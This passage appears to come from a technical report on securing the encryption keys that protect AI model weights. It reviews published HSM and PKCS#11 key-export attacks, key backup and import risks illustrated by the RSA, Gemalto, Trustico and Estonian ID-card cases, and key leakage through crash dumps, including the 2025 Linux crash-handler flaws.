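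Clulow found other attacks that worked even on keys that could not be exported. They used a PKCS#11 function that derives new keys from an existing one. DES, an old cipher, uses 56-bit keys. An attacker who derived 65,536 keys from a single DES key could find the original after about 550 billion trials on average. A machine built around a circuit board costing roughly $1,000 could run that many trials in 22 hours. Against a modern 256-bit key, the same shortcut would still leave too many trials for any computer.

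The role conflict has not become outdated in the same way, because it does not depend on key length. It also directly affects weight encryption. To release a data key, a key management service has to turn E(M, D) back into a readable D. If the service asks a PKCS#11 device to unwrap D, the device keeps D inside as a new key. To get D out in readable form, the service has to have the device decrypt it as data, so M needs the decrypt permission. A master key used this way must therefore never also have the wrap permission. If it did, an intruder on the machine running the service might be able to read the other exportable keys in the same HSM, possibly including the master keys for other models.

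### What Tookan found in 2010

*Formal Analysis of PKCS#11* (2008), by Delaune, Kremer and Steel, describes the interface as a formal model that a program can search for such weaknesses. The program looks for any series of permitted requests that ends with a readable key. They found some new attacks this way, and also proved that some configurations were safe.

Two years later, *Attacking and fixing PKCS#11 security tokens* (Bortolozzo, Centenaro and colleagues, 2010) applied this approach to real products. Its tool, Tookan, queried a device to determine which functions and settings it accepted, built a model of the device and searched the model for an attack. If the search found one, Tookan tried it on the device, because a model can contain attacks that the product would reject.

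Nine of 17 commercially available devices revealed keys that they should have protected. The other eight had severely restricted functions. Steel (2011) reported ten vulnerable devices out of 18 in *Attacking and Fixing PKCS#11 Security Tokens*, a talk on the same work the following February.

According to the project page of secgroup, the security group at Ca' Foscari University in Venice, every device that let users wrap sensitive keys was vulnerable, and the eight that resisted the attacks had done so by removing that function. None of the tested products therefore offered both key export and protection against the attacks.

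Many of the faults in the published results also had little to do with the subtleties of key separation. On six of the ten vulnerable devices in the longer list, the first fault Tookan found was that the device returned the value of a sensitive key on request, which the standard forbids. On three others, the first fault was the role conflict or its public-key equivalent, which Clulow had published seven years earlier.

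These figures describe 18 products that were on sale 16 years ago. All were USB tokens or smartcards of the sort that people carry to log in or sign documents, and none was a large HSM of the kind data centres use. The Venice group separately tested an HSM maker's software simulator, the closest thing to a large HSM, and found the role conflict in it. The group told the manufacturers about the faults at least five months before publishing them.

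### Configurations that come with a proof

Because the standard allows unsafe combinations, researchers have tried to find restrictions that make export safe. Bortolozzo and colleagues proposed a set in which a new key may either wrap and unwrap other keys or encrypt and decrypt data, but not both. An imported key may unwrap and encrypt, but not wrap or decrypt.

Caml Crush, a program that sits in front of an HSM and blocks dangerous requests, adopted these rules and added support for message authentication codes, short tags that show whether a message has changed. Stanley-Oakes found in *A Provably Secure PKCS#11 Configuration Without Authenticated Attributes* (2018) that this addition had reopened a security gap. A user could create an encryption key, wrap it and bring it back as an authentication key. Some pairs of encryption and authentication methods that are safe separately become insecure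 when they share a key. A second set of rules in Caml Crush did protect the permissions of wrapped keys, but it used a key that the program kept unencrypted in its configuration file.

The original proposal also failed under the stricter definition of security that Stanley-Oakes used. An attacker could encrypt a key of their own choosing, import it as though it were genuine and have the HSM protect data with it. Stanley-Oakes proved that a corrected version is secure, even against an attacker who obtains some keys and chooses which ones as the attack proceeds. The proof assumes that a key's permissions never change after it is created, and the configuration does not allow wrapping under public keys.

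Focardi and Luccio thought such conditions unrealistic for rented HSMs in the cloud, whose customers expect the full standard interface. Their own configuration leaves the interface alone and restricts people instead. It relies on the trusted and wrap-with-trusted attributes, which according to Stanley-Oakes entered the standard in 2004. It also adds a role that PKCS#11 doesn't have, the key manager, whose account no ordinary application may use. There are five rules:

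- Every important key is either unextractable or wrap-with-trusted from the moment of its creation.
- The security officer marks a key as trusted only if a key manager created it.
- Keys that may become trusted can only wrap and unwrap other keys, for as long as they exist.
- These keys are themselves unextractable.
- The HSM creates them itself, so no earlier copy can exist on another device with different permissions.

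Focardi and Luccio checked these rules with Tamarin, a program that proves properties of security protocols. They found that under the rules, an attacker who fully controls the ordinary applications cannot get an important key out in readable form. They also showed how to apply the rules on AWS CloudHSM, a service that rents out HSMs. This is possible because CloudHSM lets one user work with a key while only the key's owner can change its settings.

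The proof assumes that the key managers and the security officer follow the rules, and that nobody has taken over their accounts. This is a large assumption if the developer is worried about state-backed attackers, who would want those accounts most. Clulow had already criticized PKCS#11 for not requiring two people to act together for the security officer's most sensitive operations. A proof of this kind is still useful because it narrows the accounts that can leak the master key from those of every application to those of a handful of administrators, which the developer can watch closely.

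The rules also make it hard to build long chains of wrapping keys, because one trusted key can never be used to export another. An owner who needs the trusted key on several HSMs has to copy it by some other means. Focardi and Luccio note that cloud HSMs do this automatically within a cluster, through mechanisms outside PKCS#11. An "unextractable" key may therefore be on several devices, and its owner would have to learn about those copies from the provider.

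### What is known of current devices

The change that Clulow wanted has been slow to gain adoption. In 2016, the OASIS committee received *PKCS11 wrapping with templates v2*, a proposal to wrap a key's attributes together with its value. *How to wrap it up* (Dax, Künnemann and colleagues, 2019) presented a formally verified design for the same purpose. Focardi and Luccio wrote in 2021 that none of the proposed repairs had entered the standard and that its documentation did not mention the role conflict.

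Version 3.2 goes somewhat further. A draft that Bong (2025), one of its editors, submitted to the committee includes a function for authenticated unwrapping, which lets a device detect changes to a wrapped key. OASIS (2026) opened the finished specification for public review until 17 May 2026, with statements from four companies that had used it. But authentication protects only the data it covers. Thales' *CKM_AES_KW*, documentation from a large HSM maker, describes a wrapping method that protects the confidentiality and integrity of the key. If the wrapped data doesn't include the key's permissions, the importer can still choose new ones without causing the integrity check to fail.

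Makers support the attributes that prevent the conflict. Entrust, another HSM maker, explains in its documentation that the trusted and wrap-with-trusted attributes guard against someone using an untrusted key to take another key out of the HSM. Its devices also have their own, more detailed permission lists, and its software translates the PKCS#11 settings into these. An auditor would benefit from reading both the settings and the lists, because Entrust warns that at least one PKCS#11 setting, which makes a key unchangeable, applies only to requests made through PKCS#11.

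Nobody seems to have published a survey of current data-centre HSMs comparable to the one from 2010. The best recent evidence comes from Biehl and Künnemann, who wrote software that searches a given configuration for weaknesses and generates a demonstration of those it finds. They applied it to PKCS#11 and the YubiHSM 2, among others, and every demonstration worked in their experiments. Whether a key can get out of such a device depends on the permissions the device's owner has given to that key and to the other keys on it. Knowing the model number helps little, so a developer who wants to show that a master key is safe would have to produce the settings of every key in the HSM.

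### Export from cloud services

In the cloud, the risk of export depends largely on whether the customer rents an HSM or uses a key management service. AWS sells both. A CloudHSM customer gets the full PKCS#11 interface and is responsible for setting the key attributes well. The defaults may not be safe. For a similar product, Alibaba Cloud's table of attributes appears to list "true" as the default for sensitive and "false" for wrap-with-trusted. If so, a customer who accepts those defaults and makes a key extractable gets the combination that Clulow warned about, in which the key is marked sensitive but can leave under a wrapping key that nobody has approved.

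AWS's key management service gives customers no such choice. It has no command that returns a master key in readable form, so neither an administrator nor an intruder with the administrator's password can export one. The intruder can still use the service to decrypt data keys, but only through the logged interface. This is a strong reason for a developer who wants a complete log to choose the simpler product. A developer who leaves AWS cannot take the master key along, and would have to decrypt every data key and wrap it again elsewhere, but that is not much work when each model has one data key.

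Microsoft's Azure Key Vault offers an intermediate option called secure key release. The customer creates a key as exportable and attaches a release policy, which lists what a requester's attestation must contain. The service releases the key, in the encrypted form described earlier, to any TEE whose attestation satisfies the policy. The customer can also make the policy permanent, so that an intruder can't later rewrite it to admit their own program.

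Secure key release deals with another weakness that Clulow found. PKCS#11 devices would wrap an exportable key under any public key a user supplied, without checking whose it was, so an attacker could supply their own and decrypt the result. Clulow argued that the device had to check first whether the public key was authorized to receive the exported key. The trusted attribute provides this check for wrapping keys that a security officer can approve in advance. It doesn't work when a TEE creates a new key pair for each request, because an officer can't approve thousands of short-lived keys by hand. An attestation that includes the new public key allows the check to be automated.

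A developer who uses such a service has to decide which key to make exportable. If it is the data key for one model, releasing it has the same effect as in the designs described earlier, and the log entry names the right model. If it is the master key, the TEE can unwrap the data keys of every model that key protects, including models the server was never meant to run, and the log may show only one entry for all of them. The log's guarantee would then depend on the TEE keeping the master key secret and erasing it afterwards, which is a much greater responsibility than protecting one data key.

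### Keys taken from federation servers

The best-documented thefts of exportable keys in recent years involve Active Directory Federation Services (AD FS), Microsoft software that companies run on their own servers so that employees can use their office login for cloud services. The AD FS server signs login tokens with a token-signing key. A thief with that key can forge logins as Storm-0558 did, though usually only at the company the key came from.

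In the SolarWinds campaign of 2020, intruders hid malicious code in updates to a widely used network-management product. The US government attributed the campaign to Russia's foreign intelligence service. At some victims, the intruders then obtained the federation server's token-signing key and used it to forge logins to the victim's cloud accounts.

They did not need a flaw in an HSM to do this, because AD FS by default keeps the token-signing key in software, in its configuration database. That key is encrypted under another key, which is stored in the company's Active Directory, the central directory of users and machines. An intruder with enough control over the directory can read the second key and use it to decrypt the first. This is the chain of wrapping keys again, with the last key stored where administrators can read it. Companies can keep the token-signing key in an HSM instead,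 but they have to set that up themselves.

*BRICKSTORM Backdoor* (2025), by the US agencies CISA and NSA and Canada's Cyber Centre, describes a later case. BRICKSTORM is a program that gives intruders lasting, hidden access to a network, and the agencies attribute its use to groups sponsored by the Chinese state. At one organization where CISA helped with the response, the intruders got into a public-facing web server on 11 April 2024. Within two days they had copied the Active Directory database from two servers. From the web server they also reached the federation server, where they "exported cryptographic keys". They kept access to the network until at least 3 September 2025.

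The agencies do not identify the keys or say whether they were in software or hardware. The token-signing key is the obvious target on a federation server, and it was most likely stored in software, since that is the default and the intruders already had the directory database. The agencies' description would also fit an HSM with an exportable key, but not a correctly working HSM that held the key as unextractable, because the export would have failed.

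With such an HSM, the intruders could still have got into the organization's accounts. While they controlled the federation server, they could have sent the HSM false tokens to sign, and it could not have distinguished these requests from the server's own. But they would have needed the server for each new token, so the organization could have ended the forgeries by removing them from it. Once the keys had been exported, the organization had to replace the keys as well as clean the server.

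## Copies made when a key is created, imported or backed up

If the only copy of an unextractable master key is in one HSM, and that HSM fails or erases itself because someone set off its tamper sensors, nobody can unwrap the data keys again. The developer then loses every model that the master key protects, unless somebody kept the weights unencrypted, which is less secure than most ways of backing up a key. Owners therefore make backups, but somebody might use one without leaving an entry in the key-release log.

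Copies can also arise earlier, when someone creates a key outside the HSM and then imports it. People who make copies in either way are usually doing their jobs, so nothing looks wrong at the time.

### Three ways to back up a master key

| Method | Who can read the key | What record a restoration leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Wrapped transfer between HSMs | Nobody, as long as the wrapping key stays inside HSMs | An entry on the receiving HSM, if it logs imports |
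| Backup split among custodians | Enough custodians acting together, and any ordinary computer on which they combine their shares | The custodians' own paperwork, plus an entry on the receiving HSM if they use one |
| Plain file | Anyone who can open the file or a backup of the disk it is on | Possibly a file-access entry on that computer |

In a wrapped transfer, one HSM encrypts the master key and another decrypts it internally. HSM makers usually restrict their own transfer mechanisms to devices that one customer has set up as a group. The owner can also keep the wrapped key in a file and load it into a new HSM years later.

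This is the best of these methods for secrecy, but it exposes a gap in the log's guarantee, whose conditions rule out only readable copies of the master key. A copy in a second HSM isn't readable, yet whoever controls that HSM can use it to unwrap data keys. For example, an administrator could restore the backup to a spare HSM that isn't connected to the key management service, then unwrap every data key without creating an entry in the key-release log. The spare HSM may keep its own log, but an investigator would have to know that the device exists. An investigator can learn from the original HSM at most that someone made a backup, not how often anyone restored it. The developer therefore needs a list of every HSM that can open the backup, and has to collect the logs from all of them.

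A key can easily end up in a plain file. An engineer may generate it in software and save it before loading it into the HSM, or write it to disk during a move between two products that can't exchange wrapped keys. If the computer makes nightly backups, they will include the file, and deleting the original won't delete those copies. Encrypting the file with a password helps only as long as the password is hard to guess and nobody else learns it.

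Envelope encryption lets a developer avoid backing up the master key. The data key D is already readable for a short time when the developer first encrypts a model. During that time, the developer can wrap D under two master keys, M₁ and M₂, each created as unextractable in its own HSM at a different site, and store both E(M₁, D) and E(M₂, D). If one HSM fails, the other can still unwrap D, and neither master key ever has to leave its device. The drawbacks are that the record of releases is split across two logs and that an intruder needs to compromise only one of the two services. For a developer with a handful of models, these drawbacks seem preferable to looking after a backup for years.

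### Splitting a backup among custodians

In an m-of-n scheme, n custodians each hold a share of the key. Any m of them can recover it together, while fewer than m learn nothing about it. With a 3-of-5 split, the owner can lose two shares and still restore the key, and a thief would have to steal three to recover it.

In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method for splitting a key into shares. The owner picks a prime number p larger than the key and does all the arithmetic with remainders after division by p. For a threshold of three, the owner uses the formula f(x) = s + ax + bx², where s is the key and a and b are random numbers. The first custodian gets f(1), the second gets f(2), and so on. The formula has three unknown numbers, so it takes three shares to work them out.

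A toy example uses p = 31, a key s = 7 and random numbers a = 5 and b = 2:

| Custodian | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 14 | 25 | 9 | 28 | 20 |

Custodians 1, 2 and 3 recover the key by multiplying the first share by three, adding the third share and subtracting three times the second. This gives 42 + 9 − 75 = −24, and adding 31 gives 7. Other groups of three use different multipliers. Custodians 1 and 2 alone have 42 − 75 plus an unknown third share. That share could be any number from 0 to 30, each giving a different key, so all 31 keys remain equally likely. The same method works for a 256-bit key, with a much larger prime.

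If each share independently has a 5% chance of being lost over the life of the backup, the owner has about a 0.12% chance of losing the key, because at least three of the five shares would have to be lost. If one person held the whole key, the chance would be 5%. The same figures apply to theft if each share has a 5% chance of being stolen. Independence is an optimistic assumption, because five custodians who work in one building could lose their shares in the same fire, and three who report to the same manager might all hand over their shares if the manager asked.

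Who can read the key after a restoration depends on where the custodians combine their shares. If each inserts a smartcard into an HSM, the key forms only inside the device, but if they type the shares into a laptop, the laptop has a copy outside the HSM. The machine that originally split the key also had the whole key. Owners often split the wrapping key of a backup file instead of the master key, so that a thief needs the file as well as three shares.

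Three custodians who meet in private can restore the key on a compatible HSM without leaving an entry in the original HSM's log. Owners therefore rely on physical records, such as numbered tamper-evident bags, a sign-out book for the safe and minutes of each restoration signed by witnesses. A torn bag is good evidence that someone accessed the share inside, but an intact bag is weaker evidence that nobody did, because the custodian could have copied the share before sealing it.

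Some HSMs use m-of-n differently, requiring several administrators to approve a sensitive operation. These administrators hold no part of the key, so they can't rebuild it elsewhere, and the device can log each approval. But this scheme doesn't help the owner recover the key if the HSM is destroyed.

### Imported keys

Many HSMs and key management services also accept keys that the customer created elsewhere. Cloud companies market this as "bring your own key". A customer may do this to use a random number generator it trusts, move an existing key from another provider or keep a copy in case the provider loses the key.

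Wrapping a key for import protects it only in transit. After import, the HSM protects its own copy as well as it protects any other key. The owner can mark that copy unextractable, but the setting does not affect the original. The HSM cannot determine whether the original came from another HSM or an engineer's laptop, or whether anyone erased it.

PKCS#11 has an attribute called "local", which is on only if the device generated the key itself or copied it from a key it had generated. If the attribute is off, an auditor knows that the key came from outside and has to ask the people who created it what happened to the original.

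*Rebuttal*, a defence of Estonia's identity cards in ERR News, argues that citizens were not allowed to generate the keys for their own cards because those keys would have been on a computer whose security nobody could verify. The argument applies equally to a key that a company generates for its customers, as four cases from the past 16 years illustrate.

### RSA's copies of its customers' secrets

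A SecurID token is a small device that displays a login code, which changes at short intervals. The token computes each code from the time and a secret value called a seed. A server at the user's company checks the code by computing it again from its own copy of the seed, so the system needs at least two copies of every seed.

In March 2011 RSA, which made the tokens, told its customers in an open letter that intruders had taken information from its systems, some of it about SecurID. RSA said it was confident that the information did not allow "a successful direct attack" on any SecurID customer, but that it could weaken the product as part of a broader attack. The letter didn't mention seeds, but the Cyber Safety Review Board confirms that the intruders took them. Industry links the theft to Storm-0558. Tens of millions of people used the tokens at the time.

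The additional copies were therefore on RSA's own systems. The letter doesn't explain why RSA had kept them. A manufacturer has to supply each customer's server with the right seeds, and RSA may have kept copies as an ordinary backup in case a customer lost theirs, but this is only a guess.

RSA said its security systems had identified the attack while it was in progress, but its customers learned much less about it. According to SC Magazine, critics complained that RSA had not disclosed whether the thieves could now generate valid codes. *RSA Breach Fallout* (2011), a post on Columbia University's computer science site, treated the case as a lesson in the danger of such secrecy, since many companies and government agencies depended on the tokens. ITPro's *RSA offers token replacement after Lockheed attacks* (2011) reports that on 2 June RSA confirmed that the stolen information had played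 a part in an attempted attack on the defence contractor Lockheed Martin. Four days later, AFP's *RSA Security offers to replace SecurID tokens* (2011) quoted RSA's chairman as ready to replace tokens for "virtually every customer we have". RSA also admitted that it had been quietly helping government agencies and defence firms to replace theirs since the breach.

A customer who examined a token would have found nothing wrong, because the thieves had never touched it. The customer's server might have logged a login at an odd hour, but the code would have been correct. A seed alone may not have been enough to log in, since users could also have a PIN and the thief had to know which user each seed belonged to. This may be what RSA meant when it ruled out a "direct" attack. The security company Sophos nevertheless warned that anyone who obtained a seed might be able to duplicate the token's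 codes and so guess PINs.

### SIM keys on their way to the operator

The secret key in a SIM card also exists in two places, because the mobile operator needs it to recognize the card and encrypt calls. The manufacturer typically writes the key to the card and sends the operator a list of the cards and their keys. Anyone who intercepts the list and can read it gets every key on it.

In February 2015 the news site The Intercept reported that the American NSA and its British counterpart GCHQ had attacked Gemalto, the largest maker of SIM cards, in 2010 and 2011. The report relied on documents from the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, according to DW's *Gemalto admits it NSA/GCHQ hack* (2015). Gemalto's first response, *Information regarding a report mentioning a hacking of SIM card encryption keys* (2015), says the agencies were reportedly trying to reach as many phones as possible without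 operators or users knowing, rather than targeting the company itself.

Six days after the report, Gemalto (2015) published its own investigation, in which it treated the documents as genuine. It concluded that an operation by the two agencies "probably happened", but that the operation could not have led to a massive theft of keys. In June 2010, the company had noticed someone trying to spy on the office network at one of its French sites. The next month, someone sent emails in Gemalto's name to an operator, with an attachment that could download malicious code. There were also attempts to access the computers of employees who dealt with customers. Gemalto could not tell at the time who was responsible for these incidents, and linked them to the agencies only after the report appeared.

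Gemalto stressed that the intruders had reached only its office networks, where it did not store SIM keys, and that it had detected no intrusion in the networks that handled them. This offers limited reassurance, because the documents described agencies intercepting keys as suppliers and operators exchanged them, which did not require entering the protected networks. Gemalto itself wrote that the agencies had chosen this method because its networks were hard to attack. Its investigation also took less than a week and looked back almost five years, partly through old monitoring records.

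Gemalto's better argument was that by 2010 it normally sent keys through a secure transfer system, and that only "rare exceptions" could have led to theft, though it did not say how many exceptions there had been. The documents offer some support, since they list Pakistan among the targets but record that interception there failed, and Gemalto confirmed that it had used the secure system with Pakistani operators at the time. If the documents are accurate, encrypting the key lists stopped two of the best-equipped intelligence agencies in the world, at least in that case. Gemalto also pointed out that only 38 of the 1,719 key exchanges counted in one table had come from SIM suppliers, and that it had never sold cards to the Somali operator that reportedly lost 300,000 keys. These points help to clear Gemalto, but they also suggest that other companies held most of the readable copies.

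Gemalto added that stolen keys would have been of little use because most of the older 2G cards in the countries concerned were prepaid and lasted only three to six months. A short lifetime limits how long a thief can use a key to decrypt new calls, but an eavesdropper who had recorded encrypted 2G calls could still use the key to decrypt them after the card had expired.

The card's owner could not have noticed any of this, because the SIM worked normally and listening to a call over the air leaves no trace on the phone. The operator and the manufacturer could have found traces on their email systems, as Gemalto did, but not a record of which keys someone had read.

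### Certificate keys in a reseller's archive

In 2018 Trustico, a British reseller of website certificates, revealed that it held copies of its customers' private keys. A website uses its certificate together with a private key, which only the website's owner should have. Trustico resold certificates from DigiCert, a certificate authority that had taken over Symantec's certificate business.

In early February, Trustico told DigiCert that the certificates it had resold were "compromised" and asked for their mass revocation, according to The Register's *23,000 HTTPS certs will be axed in next 24 hours* (2018). *23,000 revoked certificates of Trustico-DigiCert* (2018), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, says the request covered 50,000 certificates and that DigiCert at first refused. DigiCert asked for proof, and Trustico's chief executive emailed it the private keys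 (DigiCert, 2018). DigiCert first counted about 20,000 keys and later, according to TechTarget, about 23,000.

The industry's rules require a certificate authority to revoke a compromised certificate within 24 hours, so the email meant DigiCert had to revoke the certificates. Trustico connected the revocations with Google's plan to stop trusting Symantec's certificates in Chrome, but DigiCert said the emailed keys were the only reason.

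Trustico probably had the keys because it helped customers generate certificate signing requests. Anyone who orders a certificate has to submit one of these requests, which is normally made at the same time as the key pair. A reader's comment under Schneier (2018), *E-Mailing Private HTTPS Keys*, mentions that Trustico allowed customers to generate them. A reseller that generates the request for a customer normally generates the private key too, and can save it. A critic whom Schneier quotes said that, as a general rule, resellers should never archive such keys, and was troubled that a chief executive could attach 23,000 of them to an email. In CyberScoop's *Trustico revokes 23,000 SSL certificates due to compromise*, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont concluded that the certificates had probably been exposed for some time.

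The website owners found out when DigiCert wrote to tell them that their certificates were about to stop working. Nothing on their servers could have warned them earlier. Even if a customer had imported the private key into an HSM, marked it sensitive and unextractable, and logged every signature, the log would have accurately recorded signatures made with the HSM's copy but not any made with the copy Trustico still held.

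### Estonian identity cards

Every Estonian identity card has a chip holding private keys that let the owner log in to public services, sign contracts and vote online. The state's contract with the manufacturer, again Gemalto, required the chip to generate these keys itself and never let them out. But for more than 74,000 cards, a computer generated the keys and loaded them onto the chip.

Arnis Parsovs, a researcher at the University of Tartu, discovered this without opening a card. Estonia publishes the certificates of all its cards, and each certificate contains a public key. He collected these certificates and found the same key on cards that belonged to different people (Parsovs 2020, *Estonian Electronic Identity Card*). Two chips that each generate their own random keys should never produce the same pair, so someone must have loaded the keys onto the cards. People whose cards shared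 a key could also impersonate each other.

Parsovs told the state's information system authority about this in February 2017. According to Postimees' *New ID-card fault could have been intentional*, the authority did not simply believe him, and later asked the Estonian company Cybernetica to check. Programs and chips choose the numbers in a key pair in slightly different ways, which leaves statistical patterns in the public keys. Cybernetica compared these patterns and identified 74,581 cards whose keys had almost certainly been generated outside the chip. All were older cards that people had renewed at police service points between July 2012 and July 2017.

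This was probably done to shorten the queue, since a chip can take minutes or longer to generate a key pair. Arne Ansper of Cybernetica thought Gemalto had programmed the police's machines to generate the keys outside the card to save time. The police said they had no idea. They later sued Gemalto for €152 million and argued, as ERR News' *Police claim €152 million from ID card producer Gemalto* reports, that this could have happened only with the company's knowledge. Gemalto denied any breach of contract.

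Nobody knows whether the computers that generated the keys kept copies. The official notice, ID.ee's *The PBGB will replace nearly 12,500 ID-cards*, says that whoever generated a key could use the card's functions without the card or its PIN. The authorities knew of no misuse. Ansper said that there might be no stolen keys, and that he did not know whether any investigation could establish this. The state revoked the certificates of the roughly 12,500 affected cards that were still valid, because it could no longer be confident that their keys existed only on the chip. That was the right decision, and a developer who can't account for the origin of a master key should likewise replace it with a new one created in the HSM, and create new data keys for the models.

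The owner of a card had no way to notice any of this, because the card required its PIN, signed correctly, and protected an imported key exactly as it would have protected one it had generated. Official audits also missed the problem for five years. The requirement was sound, but the manufacturer had not followed it, and the audits evidently didn't test the keys themselves. Harrik's article about Parsovs' doctoral thesis quotes an official who explained that an audit checks a process against its requirements and can't find a problem if the requirements are faulty, but that explanation doesn't fit this case.

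Parsovs would prefer a design that stays secure even if the manufacturer is malicious, and suggests threshold cryptography, in which several parties each hold part of a key and sign jointly without ever assembling it. Custodians who restore a 3-of-5 backup, by contrast, do assemble the key. He thinks threshold cryptography would need considerable research before a national card could use it.

His own method would help little with a master key for model weights, because such a key is usually symmetric and has no public half for an outsider to collect and compare. Many HSMs can output a check value, a few bytes computed from a key. An auditor can compare these values to see whether two devices appear to hold the same key, but only for devices that the developer has disclosed.

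## Crash dumps and other copies of memory

Backups and imports are deliberate, but computers also copy keys automatically. When a program crashes or memory runs short, they write the contents of memory to disk, including any keys. Data keys, which servers hold in memory while they load a model, are most at risk.

### From memory to file

Once a program in a TEE has decrypted the key management service's reply, it has the data key D as 32 unencrypted bytes, which it passes to a cipher library. AES, the standard symmetric cipher, scrambles each block of data in a series of rounds. From a 256-bit key, the library computes 15 round keys of 16 bytes each. Together these form the 240-byte key schedule, which begins with D itself, so the library now has its own copy of D. Programs usually keep the schedule in memory until they finish decrypting, because recomputing it for every block would be slow.

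More copies of D may be in message buffers, or wherever the program converted D to text and back. The temporary private key that decrypted the reply is also in memory. It is as dangerous as D, because anyone who recorded the encrypted reply on the host can decrypt it with that key, even after the program has erased D.

When a program frees memory, the contents normally remain there until something else uses the space. In 2008 researchers recovered parts of key schedules even from memory that another program had begun to reuse.

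Several kinds of file can preserve whatever is in memory:

| File | What it contains | When the computer writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Process dump | All or part of one program's memory | The program crashes, or an engineer requests a dump |
| Kernel dump | The operating system's memory and, with some settings, that of every program | The operating system crashes |
| Swap file | Parts of memory that the system has moved to disk | Memory runs short |
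| Hibernation image | Most of the memory in use | The machine saves its state and switches off |
| Virtual-machine snapshot | The virtual machine's entire memory | The host's operator saves the machine's state |

Servers rarely hibernate, but the workstation on which an engineer prepared a model might.

If a weight-serving machine crashes while loading the model, the dump may contain D, the key schedule and whatever part of the weights the server has already decrypted. A thief with a full set of decrypted weights doesn't need the key to that model. But a dump containing all the weights could be terabytes in size, which is hard to move unnoticed, and many systems truncate dumps at a set size.

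Small dumps deserve at least as much attention as large ones. Windows and many large programs use a format called a minidump, which mainly contains the stacks, the working memory of the functions that were running at the time of the crash. A minidump can contain D without the weights, and a thief who already has the encrypted file needs only D to decrypt it.

The key-release log records when the server received D. A developer should assume that every dump written from then until the key was erased contains D. If nobody has checked that the erasure works, later dumps may contain it too.

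### Keeping keys out of dumps

A server needs D only while it loads the weights. At ten gigabytes a second, decrypting a two-terabyte model takes a little over three minutes. The program can then overwrite D, the key schedule and the temporary private key. Disk-encryption keys are exposed for longer, because the software needs them for as long as the disk is in use.

Erasure doesn't help if the server crashes during those three minutes, and a damaged file or a faulty driver could well cause a crash then. It also fails if the program misses a copy. Compilers, which turn source code into runnable programs, can cause this by removing an instruction to overwrite memory that the program never reads again. Programmers therefore have to use special erasure functions that compilers don't remove. An operator may also deliberately keep D in memory so that the server can reload the model quickly after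 a fault.

Linux lets a program exclude chosen regions of its memory from process dumps, and lock regions so that the system doesn't move them to the swap file. Both settings cover only the memory that the program has marked, so if a library copies the key elsewhere, the copy goes into the dump. A kernel dump can still include the excluded regions, and hibernation writes locked memory to disk. Neither setting affects a snapshot taken by the host.

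*Scrash* (Broadwell, Harren and Sastry, 2003) describes a way to automate some of this work. Developers mark the sensitive variables in a C program, and Scrash analyses the code to find other variables that the same data can reach. It puts all of these variables in a separate region of memory and erases that region if the program crashes.

Ding, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Desensitization*, object that marking variables by hand is slow and error-prone, that the analysis scales poorly, and that the method cannot be used without a program's source code. They had not seen any system for cleaning crash reports in real use. Their objections are weaker for a small loader program like the one Anthropic planned, because its developers have the source code and a key can be in only a few places.

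Operators can also switch dumps off. Engineers then lose some of their best evidence about why a server failed, so somebody will be tempted to switch them back on when a server keeps crashing. The setting for process dumps does not affect kernel dumps, swap files or snapshots.

### The crash-handler flaws of 2025

Where crash dumps are enabled, the software that stores them also controls which users may read them. The security company Qualys (2025) disclosed in May of that year that two widely used Linux programs could let users read dumps they shouldn't have access to. The programs were Apport, which handles crashes on Ubuntu, and systemd-coredump, the default on Fedora and Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9 and 10.

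When a program crashes, the Linux kernel passes the program's memory to one of these crash handlers. Users may normally read the dumps of programs they started. They may not read the dump of a program that runs with higher privileges than they have, such as one that checks passwords, because its memory may contain secrets they are not allowed to see. The handler therefore has to find out which of the two kinds of program crashed.

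Qualys' *Local information disclosure in apport and systemd-coredump* (2025) explains that both handlers looked up the crashed program by its process ID, which Linux reuses after a process ends. An attacker with an ordinary account could crash a privileged program, kill what was left of it and start a harmless program under the same ID. For systemd-coredump (CVE-2025-4598), the swap had to happen in what Oracle describes as a small window between the kernel starting the handler and the handler reading the process's details. The handler then treated the dump as the attacker's own. Apport (CVE-2025-5054) allowed a similar swap, after which it sent the dump into a container that the attacker controlled.

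Qualys used the flaws to obtain password hashes, the scrambled form in which Linux stores passwords, on Ubuntu 24.04 and on Fedora 40 and 41.

Qualys then noticed an easier attack on systemd-coredump. The kernel keeps a flag for each process showing whether an ordinary user may see its dump, and systemd-coredump ignored this flag. Some system services start with full privileges, then continue under the account of a user who has logged in. That user could crash the service and read what remained in its memory from the privileged stage. Qualys recovered password hashes this way, and half of the private key that a machine's remote-login server uses to prove its identity. Half a key may be useless to a thief, but Qualys was certain that others could improve the attack.

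A program on a weight server might well be built like these services. If it fetched D with full privileges and then switched to an ordinary account to run the model, an intruder who had taken over that account could have crashed the program and looked for D in the dump.

In *Apport local information disclosure vulnerability fixes available*, Galland (2025) reported that Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, scored the flaws 4.7 out of 10 for severity. Canonical expected little practical impact because the attacks were complex and the demonstration leaked only hashed passwords. In August, the security specialist Solar Designer (2025) replied on the mailing list where Qualys had published its advisory. He argued that the score could be as high as 7.1, although he was unsure about part of the calculation. His own exploit for systemd-coredump, once tuned, worked reliably on a wide variety of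 systems and produced password hashes within seconds.

The higher score seems more appropriate for a machine that handles keys, because a thief can use a stolen data key as it is but would still have to guess the password behind a stolen hash. But all these attacks require an account on the machine, and very few people should have one on a weight server.

The flaws were also hard to get rid of. In 2015, 2019, 2020 and 2021, researchers published attacks on Apport based on swapping processes, and its developers added checks in response. Qualys found that one of these checks gave no protection. Until December 2022, systemd-coredump let users read the dumps of privileged programs they had started. Its developers then added the check that Qualys got around in 2025.

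The proper fix required a kernel change. The kernel can now give the handler a reference to the crashed process instead of a reusable number. Van der Waa (2025) reported on the same mailing list that kernel developer Christian Brauner had added the fixes to all the stable kernel series. Brauner (2025), in *coredump*, also proposed a safer way to pass on dumps, so that systems need not rely on highly privileged handlers, which he blamed for a continuing series of serious flaws.

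Canonical had updates ready by the day after the disclosure. Red Hat fixed version 9 of its system with *RHSA 2025:22660* (2025), which it published on 4 December, six months after the disclosure. Red Hat (2026) published an advisory for version 10 on 20 May.

Operators waiting for the fix could configure Linux not to write dumps of privileged programs or of services that had given up their privileges. This stopped the attacks, but Linux still wrote dumps of ordinary programs, which may include the one serving the model.

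### Removing secrets from a dump

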